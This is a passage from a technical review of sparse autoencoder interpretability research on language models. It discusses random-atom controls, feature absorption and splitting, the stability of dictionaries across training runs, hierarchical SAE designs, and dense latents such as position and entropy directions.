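- **Board reconstruction** first finds, for each property, all latents that are right at least 95 percent of the time when they fire. It predicts the property whenever any of them fires, and the score is the F1 of the predicted board.

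The table gives the best results for each method.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained network's dictionary clearly contains information that the network learned. This is compatible with the Pythia results, since an SAE can find tokens in a random network but can find the state of the board only in a network that computes it. Heap and colleagues point out that meaningful concepts in language are often rare, while a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be.

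This difference makes the games a better test of what SAEs do with dense variables. An Othello board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so about 34 of the 128 possible "disc of this colour on this square" properties hold on average. The probes can read nearly all 128 properties from the network's representations using a weighted sum, but the best single latents detect them poorly. The coverage score for Othello makes the latents look better than they are, because a detector that always fired would score roughly 0.4.

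Reconstruction is far higher than coverage in both games, and conjunction latents would produce that pattern. Suppose a latent fires only when there is a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4. There is a knight on f3 every time it fires, so it counts fully towards reconstruction. But if the bishop is on c4 in only a third of the positions with a knight on f3, the latent misses the other two thirds and its F1 for the knight is 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues chose their reconstruction rule partly to credit latents for common configurations of pieces. Splitting and absorption would also lower coverage more than reconstruction, so the scores alone do not show which distortion occurred.

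The state of a chess board can be partly predictable even without tracking the moves. Shi and colleagues point to a further control in the chess study. In the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, reconstruction still reached 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted, but only 0.01 when they did not. Probes on a random network also scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, which correlates with how many moves have passed.

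### Dictionaries with random atoms

The controls so far change what the SAE is trained on. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiments showed good reconstruction with poor recovery, also changed the SAE itself. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each with one of three restrictions. In the first, the atoms kept their random starting directions. In the second, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random while the SAE learned its atoms and the thresholds for its latents.

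Korznikov and colleagues mainly compare the fully trained SAE with the best restricted one on each score. On automated interpretability, which tests written descriptions of latents, the restricted SAE scored 0.87 and the trained one 0.90. The restricted SAE scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while the trained one scored 0.72 on both. They conclude that these scores cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

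The best-performing restricted SAE varies from case to case. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted SAE matches the trained one on every measure. The SAE with nearly frozen atoms matches it at editing, and the SAE with fully frozen atoms comes closest to it at probing. Across two language models, three layers and several SAE designs, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20.

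Training can also make nearly frozen atoms much less random. An atom of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular part of length 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can raise that cosine to about 0.6 by turning the perpendicular part towards the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the range allowed to any atom. This rules out an exact match, but an atom with a cosine of 0.6 is still far closer to the feature than a random direction would be. With a stricter limit of 0.95, atoms could still reach a cosine of about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

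The near match shows that atoms can have a large random part without lowering the scores much. Ordinary training may also leave a large random part in the atoms. After 10 percent of its training, an unrestricted SAE studied by Korznikov and colleagues already explained 82 percent of the variance, close to its final 86 percent, but many of its atoms still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting directions.

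When the decoder's atoms are fully frozen, the effect on a score depends on whether it measures the encoder or the decoder. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the atoms are frozen, so there is little reason to expect these two scores to fall. Freezing the encoder lowers them more. Even then, the probing score stays well above chance (0.5), because probing picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and some random directions will correlate with the concept by luck.

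Success at causal editing does depend on the trained atoms. In this test, the experimenter encodes a word such as "Paris", replaces some of its latents with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, but the SAE with frozen atoms scored only 0.05 above it. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored just 0.51 to 0.53. The restricted SAEs scored only slightly lower, but this is weak evidence that training the atoms is unnecessary, because the trained SAEs barely beat the baseline.

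Trained SAEs differ most clearly from the random controls in reconstruction, but part of that gap has nothing to do with sparse features. Frozen atoms explained 43 percent of the variance when their directions were uniformly random, and 57 percent when Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. Favouring the directions in which activations vary most therefore closes a third of the gap between uniformly random atoms and the trained SAE, which explained 85 percent. The rest must come from learning, but a dictionary of either feature combinations or true features could account for it.

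### Editing a known circuit

Makelov and colleagues used a harder editing test that strictly limited the number of latents. GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the circuit of attention heads that does this and the three properties it uses: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues changed one property in the sentence, for example by replacing Mary with another name, and recorded the new sentence's activations. They then tried to imitate the change by removing and adding a few latents in the original activations. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the recorded activations.

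The reference was a dictionary built from labelled examples. It has one vector for each value of each property, which is the average activation for that value minus the overall average. Swapping one of these vectors for another usually had the intended effect. Among SAEs trained on sentences of this type, those with the original L1 design did worse than the reference, but TopK SAEs came close to it when just two latents were exchanged.

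When Makelov and colleagues froze the atoms of the L1 SAEs at their random starting directions, editing became much worse. This agrees with the drop that Korznikov and colleagues found for fully frozen atoms. Limiting how many latents an edit may exchange makes the test more demanding, because two to six random atoms can seldom add up to a particular change. An edit without that limit could approximate the change more easily.

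Makelov and colleagues also report a less favourable result for SAEs from the frozen control in an earlier version of the paper. SAEs with random atoms, trained on the task's sentences, did about as well as fully trained SAEs that had learned from general web text. With the general SAEs, it was often necessary to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned these SAEs thoroughly, so poor training may be to blame, but most researchers use SAEs trained on general text.

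An SAE could also pass the test with one latent for each of the about 93,000 combinations of the two names and their order, because it could then make any edit by exchanging one latent. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Changing one name should leave the other name and the order in place, but exchanging a combination latent replaces all three.

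### Which scores bear on sparsity

High scores on automated interpretability and sparse probing are poor evidence that a trained network has a sparse code. Automated interpretability scores can be high for a transformer with random weights, and both scores stay high when the dictionary's atoms are random. The scores can still help locate a latent for a particular purpose, because a latent that detects a property is useful whatever direction it adds to the reconstruction.

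If a trained dictionary reconstructs activations better than a random one at the same L0, that is evidence that the activations have structure, especially if the random atoms share the activations' covariance. Good board reconstruction also indicates that this structure includes variables the network computed. Neither result distinguishes a sparse code from a dense one, because a dense code with learned structure could pass both tests. Coverage comes closer to distinguishing them because it falls when latents represent combinations of features, but it also falls when training has merely split or absorbed a feature.

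Small edits that change one property and preserve the rest are the best evidence here that individual atoms match variables the network uses. They support the claim that those variables have separate directions whose contributions roughly add. They are weaker evidence of sparsity, because Makelov and colleagues' sentences vary in only three respects. Even if a network had hundreds of variables active at once, three latents could describe its code when all but three variables were held fixed. To provide evidence that the network's code is sparse in ordinary use, the same edits would have to work with a dictionary trained on general text. In this experiment, such dictionaries did no better than random atoms trained on the task.

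## Split, absorbed and conjunctive latents in trained language models

Researchers have found split, absorbed and conjunctive latents in SAEs trained on language models. SAE training can produce all three from a sparse additive code, so their presence does not show that a model's code is dense or conjunctive. Some of the studies also measured a feature's direction without an SAE, or changed activations and recorded the effect on the model's output. These measurements are better evidence about the code than the latents are.

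### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. Linear probes could recover the first letter from these activations. For each letter, they found the closest latent in SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

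None of the SAEs matched the probes. At a low L0, the latents seldom fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. At a high L0, they missed few words but often fired on the wrong letter. The additive synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features gave the same pattern, so the pattern is not a sign of a non-additive code.

The earlier example of "short" comes from an SAE on layer 3. Latent 6510 detects words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it misses "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The cosine between its atom and the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

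To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085's atom and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The atom's cosine with the S direction is 0.12, so removing that direction leaves 99 percent of the atom's length, and almost none of the atom matters for spelling.

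This result counts against a purely conjunctive code for words and their first letters. If the model stored the S of "short" along a direction that no other word shared, removing the common S direction would have left the latent's effect intact. The prompt tests only spelling, so a smaller interaction could still exist and serve some other purpose. The test also does not distinguish a sparse code from a dense one, since absorption lowers the SAE's loss in both.

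### Measuring absorption

To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first identified the latent or latents that normally detect each letter. They collected words on which none of these latents activated but the probe was right, and ran a faster approximation of the deletion test on them. A word counted as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's atom had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly classified as having the letter.

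Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and some TopK SAEs. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The Gemma SAEs were all trained on the same model, so the differences in rate among them must come from the SAEs. A high absorption rate is therefore a poor measure of how the model stores its features.

The measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses words for which two latents share the S direction, as well as the partial absorption described earlier. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, so deleting latents at the original word has little effect. The measure covers only words whose first letter a linear probe can detect, so it can't be used to find out what an SAE does with a property that has no shared direction.

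In another experiment in the same paper, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model reported by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. With the best SAEs on layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the reported letter changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption might also explain this difference. The reported letter would be hard to change for a word like "short" because latent 1085 would still supply the S.

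### A dense property split across many latents

Some splitting does little harm. On layer 0, one SAE has a latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a lowercase l. A probe that uses both latents detects the letter with an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that uses only one. The model could represent letter and case additively, with the SAE combining them so that one latent is active instead of two, or it could store each combination separately. An interaction vector computed from two letters, each in upper and lower case, would help distinguish these possibilities.

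The splitting that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is harder to interpret. Their SAEs spread one two-valued property, which of two names comes first in a sentence, over ten or more latents with no clear individual meanings. They found this in an attention head's queries, the vectors it uses to select which earlier tokens to attend to.

In the same paper, Makelov and colleagues tested whether the contributions of names and their order add. They built two dictionaries from labelled sentences. The first has one vector for each name in each role (repeated or not) and one for each order, and it adds them. The second has a separate vector for every pairing of a name with an order, so it can also represent interactions between the two. The first dictionary's reconstructions accounted for 91 to 100 percent of the variance in the second's, depending on the type of head and activation,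 and for 96 percent in the queries of this type of head.

Interactions between names and order made up only about 4 percent of what the larger dictionary captured in those queries, so a conjunctive code of names and order is unlikely to have caused the splitting. However, neither dictionary could represent an interaction between the two names.

Density is a more plausible cause. In the sentences on which Makelov and colleagues trained these SAEs, each order occurs about half of the time, while a given name fills a given role in roughly one sentence in 200. The order of the names is thus a dense property. The model represents it almost additively, and the SAEs split it into pieces. Researchers rarely have independent evidence of how a real model encodes a dense property. The result matches Makelov and colleagues' simulation, in which dense background variation alone made an SAE split a two-valued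 feature.

In the same queries, the SAEs also missed sparse features. The head represents both the repeated name and the other name, and deleting either changes the model's output by a similar amount. Across many settings, SAEs found a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85 percent of names in the non-repeated role, but for no more than 10 percent in the repeated role. The vectors for repeated names are somewhat shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the other vectors, more latents for repeated names appeared. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature or represents it non-additively, because the feature may just be smaller than its neighbours.

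### Transplanting latents between dictionaries

If larger dictionaries combine features, some of their latents should repeat information that smaller dictionaries already contain. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving latents from one SAE to another. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

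Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. A fall in error suggests that the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. A rise suggests that the smaller SAE already represented the same content, which is now added twice. Testing every group of latents would take too long, so they used a cutoff to predict the result. In GPT-2, they called a latent novel if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE.

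By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest SAE has no close match. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. The other latents resembled ones the smallest SAE already had, and replacing those with the new versions almost always lowered the L0. Some resembled several of the smallest SAE's latents, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

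This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, and it suggests that large ones contain combinations. But the cutoff can misclassify combinations. An atom halfway between two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the cutoff. An equal combination of three perpendicular atoms has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would be classified as novel even if it added nothing new.

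The insertion test can also misclassify an interaction as redundant. Suppose the model represents "blue square" as the sum of a blue direction, a square direction and an interaction direction, all perpendicular. The first two have length 1 and the third has length γ. A small SAE with latents for blue and square misses only the interaction, so its squared error is γ². If we insert a latent that reconstructs the whole activation, the reconstruction includes blue and square twice, and the squared error becomes 2. The error therefore falls only if γ is greater than about 1.41. If γ is 1, so that the interaction is as strong as either property, the new latent would look redundant even though it contains information that the small SAE lacks.

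### Latents that break down into other latents

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first instead of on the model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four on average to describe each of the 49,152 atoms in one of the GPT-2 SAEs. These descriptions accounted for 55 percent of the variance among the atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

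The parts were meaningful enough that GPT-4o-mini, given only their descriptions, picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's atoms with the closest atoms from such an SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

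Atoms in random directions would not decompose as well. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5 percent of the squared length of another random direction. Real atoms could decompose better partly because activations vary more along some dimensions than others. Training a meta-SAE on random atoms with the same covariance as the real ones would show how much this contributes.

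A sparse additive code with a hierarchy could produce the Einstein latent, and so could a dense additive code. In the sparse code, every mention of Einstein is also a mention of a scientist, so merging the Einstein and scientist directions means one fewer latent has to be active, as with punctuation and commas. A code that gave each combination a direction perpendicular to all the others could not produce the Einstein latent, because its atoms would have no parts in common. The 45 percent of the variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained could contain directions specific to Einstein and other individuals, interactions between properties, or the meta-SAE's errors.

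This method analyses the SAE's weights, so it may find parts that the model doesn't use. For example, the Einstein atom might contain the direction for Germany even if no later layer uses it. The test on "short" shows how to check this for a single part. The "capital E" part of Einstein could likewise be an absorbed letter feature, and removing that direction from the atom would show whether the model relies on it.

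### Penalising atoms that break down

A combination is less useful to an SAE if the training objective penalises it. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and added a penalty for each atom that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. For an atom d and its reconstruction d̂, the penalty is proportional to

exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²)

This is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and approaches 0 as it gets worse. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls.

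On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5 percent. It also raised the average score on a test of written descriptions from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though only 51.6 percent of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. The SAE's squared error rose by 9.3 percent.

In Levinson's examples, the new method divided single latents by meaning. It split the latent for "too" into the senses in "too hot" and "me too", and the latent for "let" into suggestions, permissions and changes of topic. The table gives the description scores for four such words, the first two from GPT-2 large and the others from Gemma 2 9B.

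| Word | Original latent | Latents that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| too | 0.73 | 0.68, 0.17 |
| let | 0.64 | 0.65, 0.27, 0.50 |
| cookies | 0.49 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.54 |
| flash | 0.60 | 0.36, 0.73 |

In each case, at least one replacement scores lower than the original. The examples also look like feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a broad one. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model has a common feature for the word "too" as well as features for its two senses, and neither SAE can show this.

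The results at stronger penalties are more informative about the model. At the largest weight Levinson tried, the squared error rose by 13 to 20 percent, and the latents fired together more, not less. Levinson suggests that a strong penalty forces atoms apart even where the data share real structure. We would expect this if many of the model's features overlap because they belong to the same general category. A sparse hierarchy would have this overlap, but so would a dense additive code with related features.

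### Different latents from different starting points

If a model has a unique sparse dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs that start from different random weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using atoms. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared.

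Among nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30 percent of them. Many of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions, so a single SAE can lack interpretable latents that another has.

Leask and colleagues found much higher agreement in GPT-2 small, where 94 percent of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Their SAEs used an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to give more agreement than TopK. Yet TopK recovered far more of the true features than an L1 penalty did in Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, described earlier. Agreement between runs therefore does not guarantee that the latents are correct, since a training method can produce the same wrong latents in every run.

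Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains the disagreement, because absorption is more common at low L0 and their SAEs agreed less as L0 rose. They attribute it instead to a loss function with many local minima. Longer training increased agreement, which suggests that some runs had not converged. This explanation fits Korznikov and colleagues' observation that many atoms stay close to their random starting directions early in training.

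A dense additive code could also cause the disagreement, because an SAE can group dense variables in many equally good ways. Larger dictionaries would allow even more groupings, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that agreement falls as the number of latents grows. But a sparse code with a very long list of rare features could produce the same trend. Small SAEs would all learn the most common features, while each larger one would fill its extra latents with a different set of rare features.

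How often the latents fire gives some support to both explanations. The most active latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the least active in only one, as we would expect if runs differed mainly in which rare features they learned. But many of the unshared latents fired more often than typical shared ones, which rarity cannot explain. Paulo and Belrose also suggest that some features may not be linear, and that each SAE may approximate them with a different set of directions.

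Two SAEs can also have similar latents because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope did, so their latents may be less stable under a new seed than the agreement between those SAEs suggests.

### Building a hierarchy into the SAE

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption with Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design described earlier. They tried both a fixed set of group sizes and sizes drawn at random for each training batch. Martin-Linares and Ling report that these SAEs also do well on sparse probing and on tests of removing a chosen concept. But they warn that the most useful latents still vary between training runs and sparsity levels. A hierarchical objective therefore does not produce a unique dictionary.

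*Tree SAE* describes a stricter design, in which each specific latent can have a general latent as its parent and can fire only when the parent does. If the latent for S is the parent of the latent for "short", full absorption is impossible, because silencing the S latent on "short" would also silence the specific latent. The training loss also includes the error left by the general latents alone, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training periodically moves specific latents that have stopped firing to parents with larger errors.

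At an L0 of 80, a Tree SAE with four levels matched or outperformed a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on measures of splitting, absorption and the model's ability to predict text. Part of the reduction in absorption follows from the rule about parents and would occur whatever code the network used, so it is not evidence that the network has a hierarchy. The rule requires only that the parent be above zero, so in the family of solutions that Chanin and colleagues analysed, a general latent that kept 1 percent of its strength would satisfy it while a specific latent supplied the other 99 percent.

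In a Tree SAE, one general latent that responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", also fires very weakly whenever another latent fires on "Republican" or "Democrat". A test based only on which latents fire together would classify the political latent as a special case of time. To rule out such pairs, *Tree SAE* also requires both latents' atoms to point substantially along the direction that a linear probe finds for the specific concept. The political latent fails this test, while two latents for narrower expressions of time pass.

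Dense latents cause similar errors. Another latent in a Tree SAE fires on 20 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning. Many narrower latents fire only when it does, but their concepts have little in common with its atom. A tree of latents can therefore arise without a corresponding hierarchy in the model.

Matryoshka training makes reconstruction only slightly worse, which is better evidence about the network than the fall in absorption. The early latents must be finding general directions that account for much of the variation in the activations. As explained earlier, such latents would help little if every combination had its own perpendicular direction. This suggests that the model adds at least some general properties to specific ones. It does not show how many properties are active at once, because capturing a direction that the model uses on half of all inputs would improve the early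 latents' reconstruction even more than capturing a rare one.

The tests of absorption also focus on first letters, for which linear probes had already found shared directions. Success on these tests does not show that a hierarchy would help with properties that the model combines in other ways.

Researchers can also reduce splitting and absorption without assuming a hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) traces both problems to objectives that measure sparsity separately on each input, and so don't encourage an SAE to represent the same concept consistently across inputs. Adding a term that rewards this consistency reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse. The success of Matryoshka or Tree SAEs is therefore weaker evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

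## Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

Splitting, absorption and conjunction produce latents that fire less often than the features behind them, but SAEs also learn latents that are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 percent. Many dense latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and one view is that they are by-products of training that a better objective should remove. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that they instead reflect variables the model itself keeps active on a large share of tokens. If they are right, the assumption that few properties are active at once is false for at least part of the activation.

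Limiting the L0 does not prevent dense latents. As Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted in 2025, the L0 depends only on the average density of the latents, not on how widely the densities vary. One latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the L0 as 50 latents that are each active on 1 percent. Training therefore favors the dense latent if it reduces the reconstruction error more than the 50 rarer ones would.

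### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

A latent cannot be negative, so it can move the reconstruction only one way along its atom. Suppose a model stores a token's position in the text as a number along one direction v, negative early in the text and positive late. A latent with atom v can reconstruct the later positions, but the earlier ones require a second latent with atom −v. The two latents are never active together, and each is active on up to about half of the tokens.

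A single latent could cover the whole line if the SAE's constant vector moved to the negative end, but it would then be active on almost every token. If s is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average L1 penalty is 0.80 for the pair and 2.01 for a single latent that starts two standard deviations below the mean. The pair can also have a lower L0. If both latents are inactive on the 20 percent of tokens where s is closest to zero, each is active on 40 percent of tokens, and the reconstruction loses only 0.4 percent of the variance.

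*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) solves a similar toy model in which all the data lie on one line. When the data are dense, the best dictionary has two opposite latents, and the pair disappears if latents may be negative. The objective can therefore produce opposite pairs even when training works perfectly. A yes-or-no variable does not need a pair, because the constant vector can represent "no" and one latent can represent "yes". Opposite pairs are thus a sign of graded variables, and a search for pairs could miss dense yes-or-no variables.

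Sun and colleagues measure pairing with an antipodality score. If eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i and dᵢ is its atom, the score is

sᵢ = the largest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

Two exactly opposite latents have cosines of −1 and −1, so their score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no duplicates. The score rises strongly with activation density. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9, which requires both cosines to exceed 0.9 in absolute value. This held for two types of SAE in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

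*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* offers a different explanation of the pairs. It reports that the densest latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small include several pairs with nearly opposite atoms, and that the less dense latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable. It conjectures that these pairs are "symptoms of optimization failure", in which one latent cancels out mistaken activations of the other. Cancellation requires both latents to be active on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that preceded the study by Sun and colleagues, found that paired latents never occur together. This is evidence against cancellation, at least in the SAEs that the workshop paper examined, and is what we would expect if the paired latents cover two halves of a line.

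Even so, two opposite latents need not represent one variable. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose latents can be positive or negative. With half as many latents, these SAEs reconstructed the activations of two language models about as well as ordinary SAEs. But when judges compared the texts on the two sides of a latent, without knowing which SAE it came from, they rarely found an opposition they could name, such as "too high" and "too low". The two sides may often represent unrelated features that happen to point in opposite directions, as in superposition. Most of these latents were sparse, however. Only 64 of 16,384 were active at a time, an average density of 0.4 percent, so the comparison provides little evidence about dense pairs.

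### Removing the dense directions and training again

If training makes some latents dense regardless of the data, then removing the directions of the dense latents from the data should cause new dense latents to form in other directions. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and identified its dense latents. They then removed the subspace spanned by these latents from every activation and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

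At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the SAE trained without the sparse latents' subspace learned many more. Longer training did not remove dense latents, whose number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps.

This is strong evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that each direction carries a dense feature, because many sparse features can add up to a dense signal. Suppose 200 independent features are each present on 1 percent of tokens, and all have a small component along the same direction. About 87 percent of tokens then have at least one of these features. An SAE whose L0 is too low to represent every feature separately might use a dense latent for the shared component. Deleting that direction would then remove the latent even though none of the features is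 dense. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of this kind.

Dense latents probably account for much more of the variance than an equal number of sparse ones, so the two deletions may have removed very different amounts of the activation. A stricter control would delete other directions that account for as much variance as the dense latents.

Other results support the existence of a dense subspace without relying on deletion. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that SAEs with different random starting points learned nearly the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace is therefore a more reliable finding than the meaning of any one latent in it. The data may not favour any particular set of axes within the subspace, as with the Gaussian variables discussed earlier. Sun and colleagues also found that the dense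 subspaces overlap considerably across layers 10 to 22 of Gemma 2 2B, while subspaces from randomly chosen sparse latents are almost perpendicular from layer to layer.

The dense subspace is fairly small. In a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 25, Sun and colleagues count 21 dense latents of one kind, which are 20 percent of all the dense latents. The total is therefore about 105, or 0.6 percent of the dictionary. These latents span at most about 105 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, and fewer if many of them are opposite pairs. But each is active on at least 10 percent of tokens, so on average more than ten of them are active on a token. Layer 25 is unusual because the number of dense latents rises in the model's last two layers.

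A count of dense latents could also underestimate the amount of dense structure. In the earlier example with 60 yes-or-no variables, each of the 640 latents would be active on only 1.6 percent of inputs, although each variable is true half the time. Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in GPT-2 small, involving the order of two names. The deletion experiment shows that part of the code is dense, but not that most of it is or that the rest is sparse.

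### What the dense latents respond to

A dense subspace would matter more if its directions had identifiable roles, so Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents from Gemma Scope SAEs into six main classes, using an automatic test for each class.

| Class | Where it appears | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole text throughout | Rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with distance from the boundary |
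| Context-binding | Middle layers | Up to 81.5 percent of changes under steering went in the intended direction |
| Entropy-related | Tested at layer 25 | 75 percent of latents in a subspace with little direct effect on predictions were dense |
| Initial letter | Dense only in the last layer | 21 latents, 20 percent of the layer's dense latents |
| Part of speech | Mainly early layers | AUC of about 0.8 for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs (0.5 is chance) |
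| Principal component | Many layers | One opposite pair has a cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance |

The position latents have the clearest reason to be dense, because every token has a position. One of them responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Sun and colleagues found that inserting extra line breaks did not affect it, so it does not just detect the line-break character. SAEs for GPT-2 small contain similar latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the two densest latents were the same in every SAE examined. They behave like the two halves of one signed variable, since one became more active later in the text and fired on about 40 percent of tokens, while the other became more active earlier and fired on about 35 percent.

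The entropy-related latents have the strongest evidence of a causal role. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. The model's last matrix turns activations into scores for those tokens, and some directions in the activation have almost no effect on the scores through this matrix. But the model first rescales the whole activation to a standard size, so a large component along one of these directions shrinks the rest of the activation and makes the prediction less certain. Sun and colleagues lowered the entropy by removing one pair of opposite latents in this subspace, and the effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed. Other latents in the subspace had negligible effects, so their role is still unknown.

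Latents for initial letters raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One is active on 15 percent of tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affects most, 97 begin with M. This latent could be a dense feature, such as the model's probability that the next token begins with M. It could also be an aggregate, if the directions for predicting "more", "may" and "market" overlap and the SAE uses one latent for what they have in common.

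Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for these classes by hand, and their taxonomy explains fewer than half of the dense latents. They also warn in their limitations section that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own variables. A latent could mix sentence position with paragraph position and still pass a test for either.

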